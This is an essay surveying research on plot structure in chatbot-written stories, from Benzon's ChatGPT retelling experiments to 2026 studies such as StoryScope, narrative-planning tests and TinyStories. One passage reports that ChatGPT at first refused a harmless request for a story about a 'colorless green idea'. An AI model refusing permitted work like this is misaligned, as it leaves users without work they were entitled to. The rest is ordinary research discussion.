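The fixed order of segments is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the source story was in the prompt. In *ChatGPT: Tantalizing afterthoughts in search of story trajectories* (2023), Benzon himself suggested that induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had described, might account for his results as "copying with a difference". An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. When XP-708-DQ's story reaches "The people lived in", an induction head would favour "fear", because that word comes next in Aurora's story. This kind of copying could carry over all five segments in order without any internal representation of a segment, but it doesn't by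 itself explain why the knights now need a potion.

Some of the results look like too much copying from the source story. Benzon used William's story as the source for one about princess Aurora the Swift. She summons the knights, as William did, but then kills the dragon herself, and the knights only cheer. The knights are just as idle in a second version, with Aurora the Terrible. Benzon wondered whether the knights were needed for the public praise or were just left over from the source. He concluded that he couldn't tell without examining many more cases.

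In counterfactual story rewriting, a model receives a short story with one early event changed and has to rewrite the ending to fit. *DTO* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to make as few changes as coherence allows. In some examples, copying the original ending clearly makes the story incoherent. In one from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates to see museums and churches. In the changed version, the plane crashes and everyone on board dies. A human writer had Kimmy's parents plan her funeral, but a fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo repeated the original sentences, in which the travellers go shopping and visit historical sites.

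ChatGPT also told similar stories without a source story to copy, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Benzon reported the same five segments in separate sessions that began with "Tell me a story". *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* (2023) describes twenty stories he later collected with the one-word prompt "story". In another test, he edited Aurora's story so that a robot threatened the kingdom, and asked for a similar story about a man named Eliezer. ChatGPT's first attempt had a dragon and its next a sorceress, though both kept the usual order of segments. The conversation already contained stories with a dragon and a witch, so the model may have drawn on those or on its training.

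One commenter objected that the usual order doesn't show that ChatGPT had a plan. If a person wrote the first half of such a story, ChatGPT would presumably finish it in the usual way without having planned the opening. Benzon answered that the model could read the opening and continue it according to its own plan. Both explanations fit the same text. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by gpt-4o-mini, is closer to the commenter's view. It argues that language models produce strings of words, not a series of plot events as in Propp's scheme. Finished stories alone are not enough to establish either this claim or Benzon's.

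The experiments also tested only one product at one point in time. In January 2023, ChatGPT refused to tell a story about a "colorless green idea", Noam Chomsky's example of a phrase that is grammatical but meaningless. When Benzon repeated the request in February, ChatGPT wrote the story, as he notes in *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023). He also chose the substitutions, divided the stories into segments and interpreted the differences himself.

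### Measurements from 2026

Several recent studies measure parts of what Benzon observed, but none described here repeats his twelve substitutions. The closest in design is *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), which compares the vocabulary of stories for a daughter with that of stories for a son. It generates stories repeatedly while holding the model, the narrator's role and the cultural setting fixed. The models have no source story to copy, so any consistent difference must come from the prompt and their training. This is a better controlled version of the contrast between sword and song that first interested Benzon. But it changes the child who will hear the story instead of a character, and word counts don't show the order of segments.

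In *CineSubBench* (2026), models write about a film's narrative from its subtitles, once with the central characters' original names and once with substitutes. With the substitutes, average narrative scores fell for all five models, by 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.35 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the other three, the uncertainty intervals included zero. The paper also notes that a new name can change several things at once, including gender cues, cultural associations, familiarity and how the name splits into tokens. XP-708-DQ likewise differs from Aurora in much more than being a robot.

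How far one change spreads can also be measured. *From We to Me* (2026) rewrites individualistic stories as collectivistic ones and the reverse. Its method had to alter a median of 32.11% of the tokens. The method deliberately targets the passages that need changing, so this figure doesn't estimate how far a change would spread in Benzon's setting. DeepSeek, another model in the comparison, achieved a 6% better shift but lost considerably more of the original story.

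*Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026) reverses Benzon's procedure. Its prompt specifies the same characters and setting but new turning points, such as a different main opportunity about 10% of the way through and a different major setback at about 70%. Such pairs could help separate the effect of a character from that of a plot. They can't be used to test whether the order of segments survives, because the prompt requires the new story's five sections to match the original's.

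*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a related, quantitative account of nesting. It models a text as a tree of chunks within chunks and assumes that human working memory limits how many parts each chunk can have. On this account, a reader first infers the general topic, then the role of the current passage, and finally the grammar that narrows down the next word. This resembles Benzon's hierarchy, but it is a theory of text in general, and a text can have nested parts even if the network that produced it keeps no record of them.

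### A stronger experiment

A better test would use many samples, perhaps a hundred for each substitution, from several chatbots, with the same instruction in a new conversation each time. It would also need a baseline, because some wording will change even if Aurora is only renamed princess Elena. Only changes beyond that amount would count as the effect of a new character. Before anyone generated a story, separate raters would give each substitution two scores, one for how different the new character is and one for how badly it fits the source's plot.

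To test for copying, the researchers would vary the source:

- *No source.* The prompt asks only for a hero story about William the Lazy.
- *Shuffled source.* The five paragraphs appear in a random order. If the retellings keep that order, the model is copying it. If they restore the usual one, the order comes from training.
- *Unfamiliar plot.* A village builds a bridge over dry ground, quarrels about it for years and is glad of it when the river changes course. Here the solution comes before the problem, so a model that has only learned the standard hero story should tend to rearrange it.

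Coders who knew neither the substitution nor the conjecture would then mark where each segment begins, using a list of labels that includes some false ones. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agreed on 85% of sentences and chance would give 25%, κ would be 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Measuring agreement matters because coders can label the same event differently. In William's story, the potion comes in the fourth paragraph and the fight in the fifth, so one coder might put the potion under Plan and another under Execute.

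Low agreement between coders would mean the five segments are too vague to test. If coders did agree, the conjecture would be weakened if stories without a source had no stable order, or if the effects of substitutions that raters had scored as larger spread no further than those of small ones. If nearly every retelling kept a shuffled order, that would not refute the conjecture, but it would remove the support that the original experiments seemed to give.

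With an open-weight model, researchers could also compare the probabilities directly. They would give the model two slightly different openings, each followed by the same continuation, and compare its next-token distributions P and Q at every position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)), measures the difference and is zero when the two are identical. If the openings describe different kinds of world, the divergence should persist through all five segments. If they differ only in an incidental detail, such as the weather on the first morning, it should drop noticeably when the next segment begins. It would count against the conjecture if the divergence faded at the same rate within segments as across their boundaries, even if every finished story had all five segments in order.

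## Plot, motive and conflict in finished stories

Benzon's five segments describe one kind of hero story, and he marked them by hand. To compare the plots of many different stories, researchers need more general measures. Some researchers mark the points where a plot turns, some trace how the main character's fortunes rise and fall, and others check whether each event has a cause and each action a motive.

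The results can concern any of three abilities, and a model may have some without the others. For example, it may recognise a tragic ending and write one when asked, but hardly ever write one unprompted.

### Turning points and story arcs

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study of the shape of chatbot plots. It uses five turning points from earlier research on film plots. An *opportunity* starts the story, a *change of plans* sets or changes the main goal, and a *point of no return* commits the characters to it. A *major setback* follows, and the *climax* resolves the central conflict. In a longer version of Ruth's story, these might be the flood, her decision to follow the river, her departure in a borrowed canoe, the sinking of the canoe, and the discovery of the boat in the reeds. The position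 of a turning point is its sentence number divided by the total number of sentences, so 0.5 is the middle of the story.

They also sorted stories into seven arcs according to how the main character's fortunes change, based on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Ruth's story is a "Man in a Hole", in which a good situation gives way to a crisis and the character finds a way out. If a second flood then took the boat for good, the story would be an "Oedipus" (a fall, a rise and a final fall).

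Tian and colleagues collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of lesser-known recent films and changed the names in them. GPT-4 then wrote a matching summary for each film from its altered title, genre and opening situation. Sixteen annotators, who had studied English or had experience in story analysis, marked 440 of the summaries, with three annotators for each. Their agreement was 0.90 for turning points (rank correlation) and 0.62 for arcs (Cohen's kappa).

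GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where human writers did, but its major setbacks and climaxes came too early. More than half of its stories followed the "Man in a Hole" arc, which was also the most common arc in the human stories. "Riches to Rags", a steady decline, made up 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while "Oedipus" made up 9.3% and 1.7%. "Rags to Riches", a steady rise, was more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human ones.

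Disagreement between annotators can't explain differences this large. But a Wikipedia summary compresses a whole film, while GPT-4 generated its plots at summary length, which may explain some of the missing setbacks. Tian and colleagues also found that human stories were more emotionally intense, especially in the second half. That result is less secure because GPT-4 helped score both its own stories and the human ones. It chose adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, and a word list was used to convert them into scores.

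### Causes, motives and conflict as a planning problem

An arc describes the shape of a plot but not the causes that connect its events. Ruth's fortunes would fall and rise in the same way if the boat vanished and came back for no reason. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (Wang and Kreminski, 2025) tests how well models handle causes, motives and conflict, using problems from narrative planning, the line of research that includes TALE-SPIN. Each problem describes the characters, places and objects, the state of the world at the start, and the state it must reach. It also lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The model has to answer with a sequence of these actions rather than prose.

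In the Aladdin problem, King Jafar must end up married to Jasmine, and the spirit of a magic lamp must die. A dragon has the lamp, and only Aladdin can kill the dragon, but Jafar can give Aladdin orders. The shortest solution has twelve steps. The part in which Jafar gets the lamp is enough to show how the test works. Here is a simplified valid plan for it, which takes Jafar's order as given:

1. Jafar orders Aladdin to get him the lamp.
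2. Aladdin travels to the dragon.
3. Aladdin kills the dragon.
4. Aladdin takes the lamp from the dragon's body.
5. Aladdin returns to the castle.
6. Aladdin gives the lamp to Jafar.

The plan is *causally sound* because the conditions for each action hold when it happens. Aladdin must be near the dragon to kill it, the dragon must be dead before he can take the lamp, and he must have the lamp and be back at the castle to hand it over. A causal link connects two actions when the earlier one makes a condition of the later one true. Deleting step 3 removes the link to step 4 and makes the plan invalid.

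The plan also meets the requirement of *character intention*, which is that every deliberate action must belong to a "commitment frame", a series of actions by one character in pursuit of one intention. An earlier event must give the character this intention, the last action must fulfil it, and a chain of causal links must lead from each of the other actions to the last one. The order in step 1 gives Aladdin the intention that Jafar should have the lamp, and step 6 fulfils it.

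Suppose that in step 1 Jafar instead orders Aladdin to kill the dragon, and the other steps stay the same. Every action is still possible, and the lamp still reaches Jafar. But the order explains only steps 2 and 3, and Aladdin has no stated reason for steps 4 to 6, so the plan is causally sound but invalid. OpenAI's o1 made much the same mistake in some of its plans, where Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the lamp and casts a spell without a valid motive.

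*Conflict* means that one character's action would undo something another character's plan depends on. In a Western, a parent steals medicine (a_1) to heal a child with a snakebite (a_2). The two actions are linked by a condition p, that the parent has the medicine. If the shop owner takes the medicine back before the parent can use it (a_0), p is no longer true and the healing fails. Formally, a conflict consists of the two characters, the link from a_1 to a_2 through p, and the threatening action a_0. At least one of a_0 and a_2 must be an action that the character intends but doesn't carry out.

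A logic program checked all the plans, so no language model or human had to judge them. The simplest problem is about a secret agent who collects the necessary items, gets past some guards and kills a mastermind. It has only one acting character, whose goal is also the goal of the story. Each model had 30 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Secret agent (causes) | Aladdin (motives) | Western (conflict) |
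|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Only o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generate long working notes before they answer, solved the Aladdin problem at all. The problem's size doesn't fully explain its difficulty. With one intermediary between Jafar and Aladdin, it has 666 possible actions, but o1 did much better on the secret agent's problem on a ten-by-ten map, which has 608.

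Wang and Kreminski suggest that stories may be poor training for this task, since writers seldom state the intention behind every action and often leave it ambiguous on purpose. That seems plausible, but a reader of the invalid plan could also easily suppose that Aladdin wants to please the king, just as a reader of Ruth's story supplies her unstated plan. The prompts ruled out motives from outside the plan, so o1 failed to follow an instruction, but its plots might still satisfy an ordinary reader.

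Conversely, a valid plan can make a bad story. In one of o1's Westerns, the parent takes the medicine away from the child in order to heal the child. This meets the formal definition of conflict because the child also plans to use the medicine. In others, characters intend to take the medicine but never travel to the shop, because the checker didn't enforce the conditions for actions that nobody carries out.

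All six models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The test also requires someone to describe each story world in formal terms. Fletcher and Muise, in *Towards LLM-Driven Synthesis of Narrative Planning Models*, describe a preliminary system in which a language model extracts such a description from a narrative text. If the system becomes reliable, researchers could use a similar test to check the causes and motives in ordinary prose.

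### Human and AI fiction in 2026

The largest comparison for newer models is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). It took 10,272 published short stories and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a writing prompt from each. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then wrote a story for every prompt. With the human originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

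To find out what to measure, Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 summarise the structure of 600 stories and compare the versions written for the same prompt. It then proposed questions with fixed answers, such as whether the main character's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. After merging duplicates, they had 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. These are some of the results that concern plot and telling:

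| Property | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The main character's choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The story resolves through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Continuity of the main causal chain (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
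| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| A surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

The AI stories have enough causal connections. If anything, they have too few loose ends, and their narrators are more likely to explain what the story means. The differences on the five-point scales are small, but many point in the same direction. A classifier that used 257 questions about narrative, and none about style, distinguished human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives the two classes equal weight) of 93.2%. With only the questions about plot, the score was 74.5%.

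Length can't explain the result, although the AI stories were shorter on average. When Russell and colleagues compared stories of similar length, the classifier's score was still 93.2%. Clichés aren't the main explanation either. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite clichéd and overwritten passages in 278 of its stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

The properties in the table overstate how much the stories differ in general, because Russell and colleagues chose properties that separate human from AI stories. An editor had also approved the human stories. The inferred prompts were meant to preserve a story's "thematic direction", so the models may have received a theme that the human author never stated. A model told that a story is about forgiveness could easily overemphasize forgiveness.

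Two people checked Gemini's answers on 240 items from twelve stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged a kappa of 0.84, while their agreement with each other was 0.74. This is good evidence that the answers are usable overall, but twelve stories are too few to show that each of the 304 questions works. Gemini 3 Flash had also written a sixth of the stories, though it wasn't told which ones.

High agreement on such questions doesn't make a model a good judge of fiction. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing assistant developed with professional writers, reports that models from late 2023 could not evaluate stories with tests designed for creative writing. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), three model judges looked for contradictions in 120 generated stories, and their majority vote matched people's judgments with 85.7% accuracy. Finding contradictions is a different task from recognising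 a motive or a climax.

The five models also differ from one another. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those of any other source, including the human authors. GPT-5.4 subverts expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models, and it leaves reconciliations ambiguous. Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings. A tidy plot can be bleak, so these figures don't show whether current models still avoid tragic arcs, as GPT-4 did.

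Smaller studies partly support this picture. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) analyses Chinese web fiction with 34 plot functions adapted from Propp and attributes the dullness of AI stories to a "structural collapse" into simple plot templates. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) finds that models write more than human authors about space as characters perceive it, and less about space in which characters act. This fits the StoryScope data, in which 81% of AI stories and 38% of human stories convey emotion mainly through the body.

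*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses a comparison of stories written for sequences of film images, in which the human stories were less predictable and more cohesive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the tighter causal chains in StoryScope, because the comparison measured things such as how consistently a text keeps referring to its characters, and a plot can have a clear chain of causes even if some of its characters stop being mentioned.

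*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025), an earlier study, compared character networks using science fiction by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both. According to Russell and colleagues, it found that AI fiction has simpler social structures. In their own data, however, GPT-5.4's casts are as ensemble-heavy as those of human authors. The two studies use different measures, but chatbot stories evidently do not always have simple casts.

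### Recognising a structure

Tian and colleagues tested whether models recognise structure in a given text by asking several of them to find the sentences containing the turning points in film summaries. Gemini 1.0 Pro found 31.3% and GPT-4 found 25.3%. People doing the same task found only 46.6%, so picking the exact sentence is hard even for them. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 identified the story arc correctly in more than 35% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing. They came close to human accuracy only when the prompt also included the locations of the turning points.

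Models recognise some parts of a story much more easily than others. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) compared four models' story-grammar labels with a person's. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for outcomes, 0.61 for goals and 0.45 for attempts. An outcome usually has its own sentence, but recognising "she walked downstream" as an attempt requires connecting it with a goal that was stated earlier or not stated at all. Motives were also the main difficulty in the Aladdin problem, though the models and tasks were different. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* similarly finds that models detect the climax more accurately than other turning points.

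In *FocalLens* (2026), GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the narrative perspective in two works of fiction. In Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, all three had the most trouble with external focalization, in which the narrator reports only what an observer could see or hear. Two texts are too few for a general conclusion, but the results suggest that newer models still have difficulty identifying some narrative perspectives.

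There are still few good tests of this ability. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) divided narrative understanding into fifty tasks and compared them with 78 existing benchmarks, or standard tests. Half of the benchmarks had no available data, and the rest covered only about 27% of the tasks. Most tested a story's content, only two tested perspective or style, and none was ready to use for events. Nearly all assumed a single right answer, which suits questions about a character's name better than questions about suspense.

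Their own trial used three small open models, which averaged between 26.5% and 37.3%. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 100% on a test of emotions and 0% on two other tests. Such uneven scores seem to reflect a problem with the format of the answers more than what the model understood.

### Missing ability or a tidy default

Asking a model for a particular structure can show whether it is unable to produce it or just tends not to. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each of the seven arcs, it succeeded 54% of the time on average. Only 1.7% of its unprompted stories had the Oedipus arc, but it produced that arc in 64% of attempts when asked, so it could write such a plot but rarely did so unprompted.

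Tian and colleagues attribute the failures partly to difficulty with negative plots, but their figures only partly support this. Attempts at "Icarus", a rise followed by a sharp fall, succeeded 67% of the time. Attempts at "Cinderella", which ends happily after a rise and a fall, succeeded only 33% of the time, which a tendency towards happy endings can't explain.

Their other writing experiment gives clearer evidence of a default. GPT-4 first wrote an outline and then a story. In one version, the prompt also included definitions of the last three turning points and an instruction to mark them in the outline. Annotators ranked this version best for suspense in 48.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the plain outline. A third version, which used a setback and climax written by humans, did no better, at 46.1%. So GPT-4 could invent a suitable setback but needed a reminder to give it enough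 weight.

StoryScope has no such experiment for the tidy plots of 2026, since nobody asked the models for subplots or ambiguous endings. But 38% of the AI stories had a morally ambiguous main character and 21% had subplots, so the models probably know how to write both. *Fabula* also cites an experiment in which models were trained further on the work of particular writers, then produced short prose in their style that did well with expert judges in blind tests. This suggests that training can change at least some of the defaults. Tian and colleagues guess that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes stories more positive, but they didn't compare GPT-4 with its base model.

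The planning failures are different because they persisted even when the prompt defined a valid plan and asked for one. Still, they may not all reflect the same kind of missing knowledge. GPT-4o solved the secret agent's problem in 13 of 30 attempts when it wrote the whole plan at once, and in 29 when it gave one action at a time and a logic program reported the new state of the world after each one. It could evidently choose a suitable next action, but it couldn't reliably work out the consequences of its earlier ones. Wang and Kreminski didn't try this with the Aladdin problem, so we don't know whether a running record of each character's intentions would have helped there.

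GPT-4 wrote a Riches to Rags arc in 1.3% of its stories without being asked for one, and in 33% of its attempts on request. It may have failed because its tendency towards happy endings was stronger than the instruction, or because it had trouble keeping to a steady decline. The first explanation is probably right if the failed stories mostly ended in a rescue, and the second if the characters' fortunes rose and fell throughout.

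## How narrative structure is learned from training text

GPT-4 rarely wrote a tragic arc unprompted, but it often could when asked, so it must have learned how such a plot goes. Pretraining doesn't teach plots separately, so a model learns about stories to the extent that this helps it predict the next token.

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) illustrates how a little knowledge about motives can help a model predict text, using a sentence that begins "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". Grammar allows almost any noun next, but a model that puts most of its probability on words for food will have a lower prediction loss. To do that, it has to connect being hungry with looking for food.

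### The value of knowing the kind of story

Knowing what kind of story a text is can help in the same way. Suppose every story is either a quest or a tragedy, and the two are equally common. A particular opening has a likelihood of 0.08 in quests and 0.02 in tragedies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a story with this opening is a quest is:

P(quest | opening) = (0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.8

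Now suppose that the next word is "home" with probability 0.30 in a quest and 0.05 in a tragedy. The best forecast averages the two:

P("home" | opening) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

A model that ignored what the opening reveals about the kind of story would give each kind equal weight and forecast a probability of 0.175 for "home", instead of 0.25. If "home" does come next, the prediction loss is 1.39 for the better forecast and 1.74 for the worse one (using natural logarithms). If another word comes next, the better forecast does slightly worse, because it gave "home" more probability. Over many such stories, the better forecast lowers the average loss for predicting whether "home" comes next from 0.580 to 0.562. The gain is small, but the kind of story affects many words, and pretraining can cover trillions of them. Each word also provides new evidence about the kind of story. Once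 "home" has appeared, the probability of a quest rises to 0.24 / 0.25 = 96%.

The calculation shows that tracking the kind of story helps, but not that a network stores it as a separate variable. Associations between words could be enough to arrive at 0.25, as with the novelist's slow and fast rivers.

### Event chains in newspaper text

The example assumes that real texts have such regularities, and that a program can find them without being told what a quest is. Chambers and Jurafsky (2008) tested this assumption for sequences of events in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*. In the 1970s, researchers had written such sequences by hand and called them scripts. The restaurant script, for example, had a customer, a waiter and a cook, and events such as entering, sitting down and asking for a menu. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, TALE-SPIN drew on the same work.

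Chambers and Jurafsky had a program collect verbs that share a participant from about a million news articles. Each event is a verb together with the participant's grammatical role. This lets the program learn that the *object* of "push" tends to be the *subject* of "fall", and not just that the two verbs go together. It scores each pair of events by pointwise mutual information:

pmi(e_1, e_2) = log [ P(e_1, e_2) / (P(e_1) × P(e_2)) ]

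The score is the natural log of a ratio. The numerator is the proportion of all event pairs sharing a participant that are this pair, and the denominator is the proportion expected by chance. In an invented example, if "arrested X" has a probability of 1% and "charged X" 2%, the expected figure for the pair is 0.02%. If the actual figure is 0.2%, the pair is ten times as common as expected by chance, and its score is the log of 10, or about 2.3. Unrelated events score about zero.

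To extend a chain, the program adds up a candidate's scores with all the events already in it. One chain started with three events: X pleaded, X admits, and someone convicted X. These were the six most likely additions:

| Candidate event | Score |
|---|---|
| someone sentenced X | 0.89 |
| someone paroled X | 0.76 |
| someone fired X | 0.75 |
| someone indicted X | 0.74 |
| someone fined X | 0.73 |
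| X denied | 0.73 |

Most of these belong to a criminal case, although nobody had told the program what a trial is.

To test the method, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event at a time from 69 news stories and had the program rank candidates for the gap. Across 740 gaps, the missing verb ranked 1,160th on average out of about 9,000. When the program counted all verbs in the same article, whether or not they shared a participant, the average rank was 1,826th, so following one participant through a text helps find related events. An average rank of 1,160th is still poor, but the test was meant only for comparing methods, and they did not claim that people could solve it.

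The score for two events is the same in either order, so it can't show which came first. The order in which an article mentions events is also unreliable, since a news report may give the prison sentence before describing the crime. Chambers and Jurafsky therefore used a second program that had learned from TimeBank, a collection of texts in which people had labelled how events relate in time. The program used clues such as tense, and on TimeBank it correctly identified whether one event came before another 72.1% of the time. They ran it on the news articles and counted how often it placed each event before each of the others.

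These counts were more reliable than the individual judgments. Chambers and Jurafsky used them to compare the true order of each chain with a random one, and the true order scored higher in 75% of cases, or 89% for chains with at least ten ordered pairs of events. The program's chain about prosecution was very accurate. Its chain about employment also contained births, graduations and deaths, because the program had learned from obituaries too. Some of these events were in the wrong place.

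The study found related events in unlabelled text, but needed some human labels to put them in order. A language model gets no such labels in pretraining, but it must predict words such as "after" and "had pleaded", so it has access to the same clues about the order of events.

### Narrative in a pretraining corpus

Chatbots learn from more than news. Johnson and colleagues measured narrative qualities across the Dolma corpus, using their eleven dimensions and event density. One measure, *causal density*, is the proportion of neighbouring event pairs in which one event causes the other or makes it possible. In Ruth's story, "walked" and "found" would count as such a pair, because she couldn't have found the boat without going downstream.

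The researchers worked with three-sentence passages. One researcher labelled 400 passages by hand, and two others labelled some of the same passages as a check. The open model Gemma 4 31B then labelled two samples of 25,000 passages, and the researchers used its labels to train NarraBERT, a pair of much smaller classifiers. They used NarraBERT and an existing event-detection program to label about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents, creating a dataset called NarraDolma.

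This table compares how well people agreed with each other and how well the software agreed with people. The first nine rows give Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. The last three give F1 scores, for which 1 is also perfect.

| Measure | Between people | Software and people |
|---|---|---|
| Focalization | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
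| Thoughts | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Change of state | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Anchoring in time | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Anchoring in place | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Sensory detail | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Events (for event density) | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Order of events | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Causal relation | 0.90 | 0.73 |

NarraBERT agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other on focalization and emotion, but clearly less well on sensory detail and causal relations. Averaging over millions of passages largely cancels out random errors but not systematic ones, some of which NarraBERT may have picked up from Gemma.

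Most documents scored close to the minimum on all five agency dimensions, because web text rarely presents events from someone's point of view. Scores for setting varied more, since dates and place names are common everywhere. Some measures tended to rise together: focalization, emotion and thoughts (average correlation 0.75), and concreteness and sensory detail (0.76). Texts with much inner life were slightly less anchored in time and place (−0.23).

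Narrative qualities also differed by where a text came from:

- *Source.* Posts from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, scored high on focalization and conflict but lower on anchoring in time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile.
- *Topic.* Texts about history were strongly anchored in time but low on focalization, while those about literature and social life were the reverse. Texts about crime and law had plenty of conflict but little focalization.
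- *Format.* Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization. Tutorials were concrete but low on most other measures.

A model could thus learn different things about stories from very different texts. A court report may describe a fight, a witness and a verdict without giving anyone's thoughts, while a Reddit post may consist almost entirely of feelings about one past event. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a training mix with a lot of Reddit would have plenty of inner life but little event structure or story-world texture.

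But these labels are rough guides. Scores within a typical source varied almost as much as in the whole dataset, with a standard deviation 0.96 times as large. The ratio was 0.92 for topics and 0.89 for formats. Reddit was more varied than the whole dataset (1.09), while software documentation and similar texts were very uniform (0.31). A developer who wanted more of one narrative quality would therefore have to select individual texts, because adding more Reddit would bring in many kinds of text.

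The study's averages overstate how much narrative Dolma contains, because three quarters of the passages came from those that a classifier had already rated as probably narrative, and the researchers left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. Three sentences are also too few to measure most plots, in which the solution comes long after the problem. The most important limit is that Johnson and colleagues describe the data but do not show what any model learned from it. They suggest training models on different mixes of data and examining them at several stages of training.

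### Small models trained on simple stories

TinyStories is an early experiment with controlled training text. In 2023, small models such as GPT-2-Small wrote poor English and soon became incoherent. Eldan and Li wanted to know whether such models were too small to write coherently, or whether text from the web was too varied for them to learn from. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Each story had to include a random verb, noun and adjective, and often features such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Without these requirements, the stories would have been very repetitive.

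TinyStories has about 2 million stories averaging 175 words, or roughly 350 million words in total. Dolma has about 3 trillion tokens. If only one in a thousand of those belonged to a story, that would still be 3 billion tokens, several times as many as in TinyStories. So a large model can train on plenty of stories even if they are rare on the web.

Eldan and Li trained models of many sizes and gave them about fifty story openings to continue. GPT-4 graded the results out of ten. The next table shows models with eight layers, in which a longer hidden state means a larger model. The plot scores come from versions trained to write stories from instructions.

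| Numbers in each hidden state | Grammar | Consistency | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 6.16 | 5.97 |
| 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.23 | 6.54 |
| 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 7.26 | 6.85 |
| 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.26 | 8.21 |

GPT-2-large, which has 774 million weights and was trained on web text, scored only 6.43 for grammar and 6.04 for consistency. Models with fewer than 10 million weights scored higher. The comparison favours the smaller models because the test used the kind of story they had trained on, but it shows that a model can write a simple, connected story without being large or training on a broad range of web text.

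Eldan and Li conclude that grammar comes first and that consistency and creativity need larger models. During training, the grammar score leveled off before the other two scores, but the evidence across model sizes is less clear. On a scale where 0 is the lowest score of any model and 1 is GPT-4's, the model that uses 128 numbers per token scores 0.66 for grammar and 0.62 for consistency, and the one that uses 768 scores 0.97 and 0.92. Only the smallest models have a large gap between grammar and consistency. Creativity lags further behind, at 0.77 for the model that uses 768 numbers.

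The number of layers mattered most for staying consistent with the opening and following instructions. With hidden states of 768 numbers, going from one layer to two raised consistency from 7.25 to 8.42 and instruction-following from 5.81 to 7.97. This makes sense because the attention heads in a one-layer model can only bring in the starting lists of numbers for earlier tokens, not anything the network has since computed about them. Knowledge of facts, such as whether cows can fly, depended more on the length of the hidden state.

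The failures show what a model can lack even when its grammar is good. In one opening, Lucy climbs a ladder that is leaning on a wall. When she reaches the top, the ladder falls and leaves her stuck, and a park ranger notices her. The models continued as follows:

- With 2.5 million weights, Lucy and the ranger "climb up the ladder" and reach the bottom.
- With 8.3 million, the ranger helps Lucy get to the top, where she already is.
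- With 21 million but only one layer, Lucy climbs the ladder and rescues Lucy.
- With 28 million and eight layers, the ranger helps Lucy down, as the story requires.

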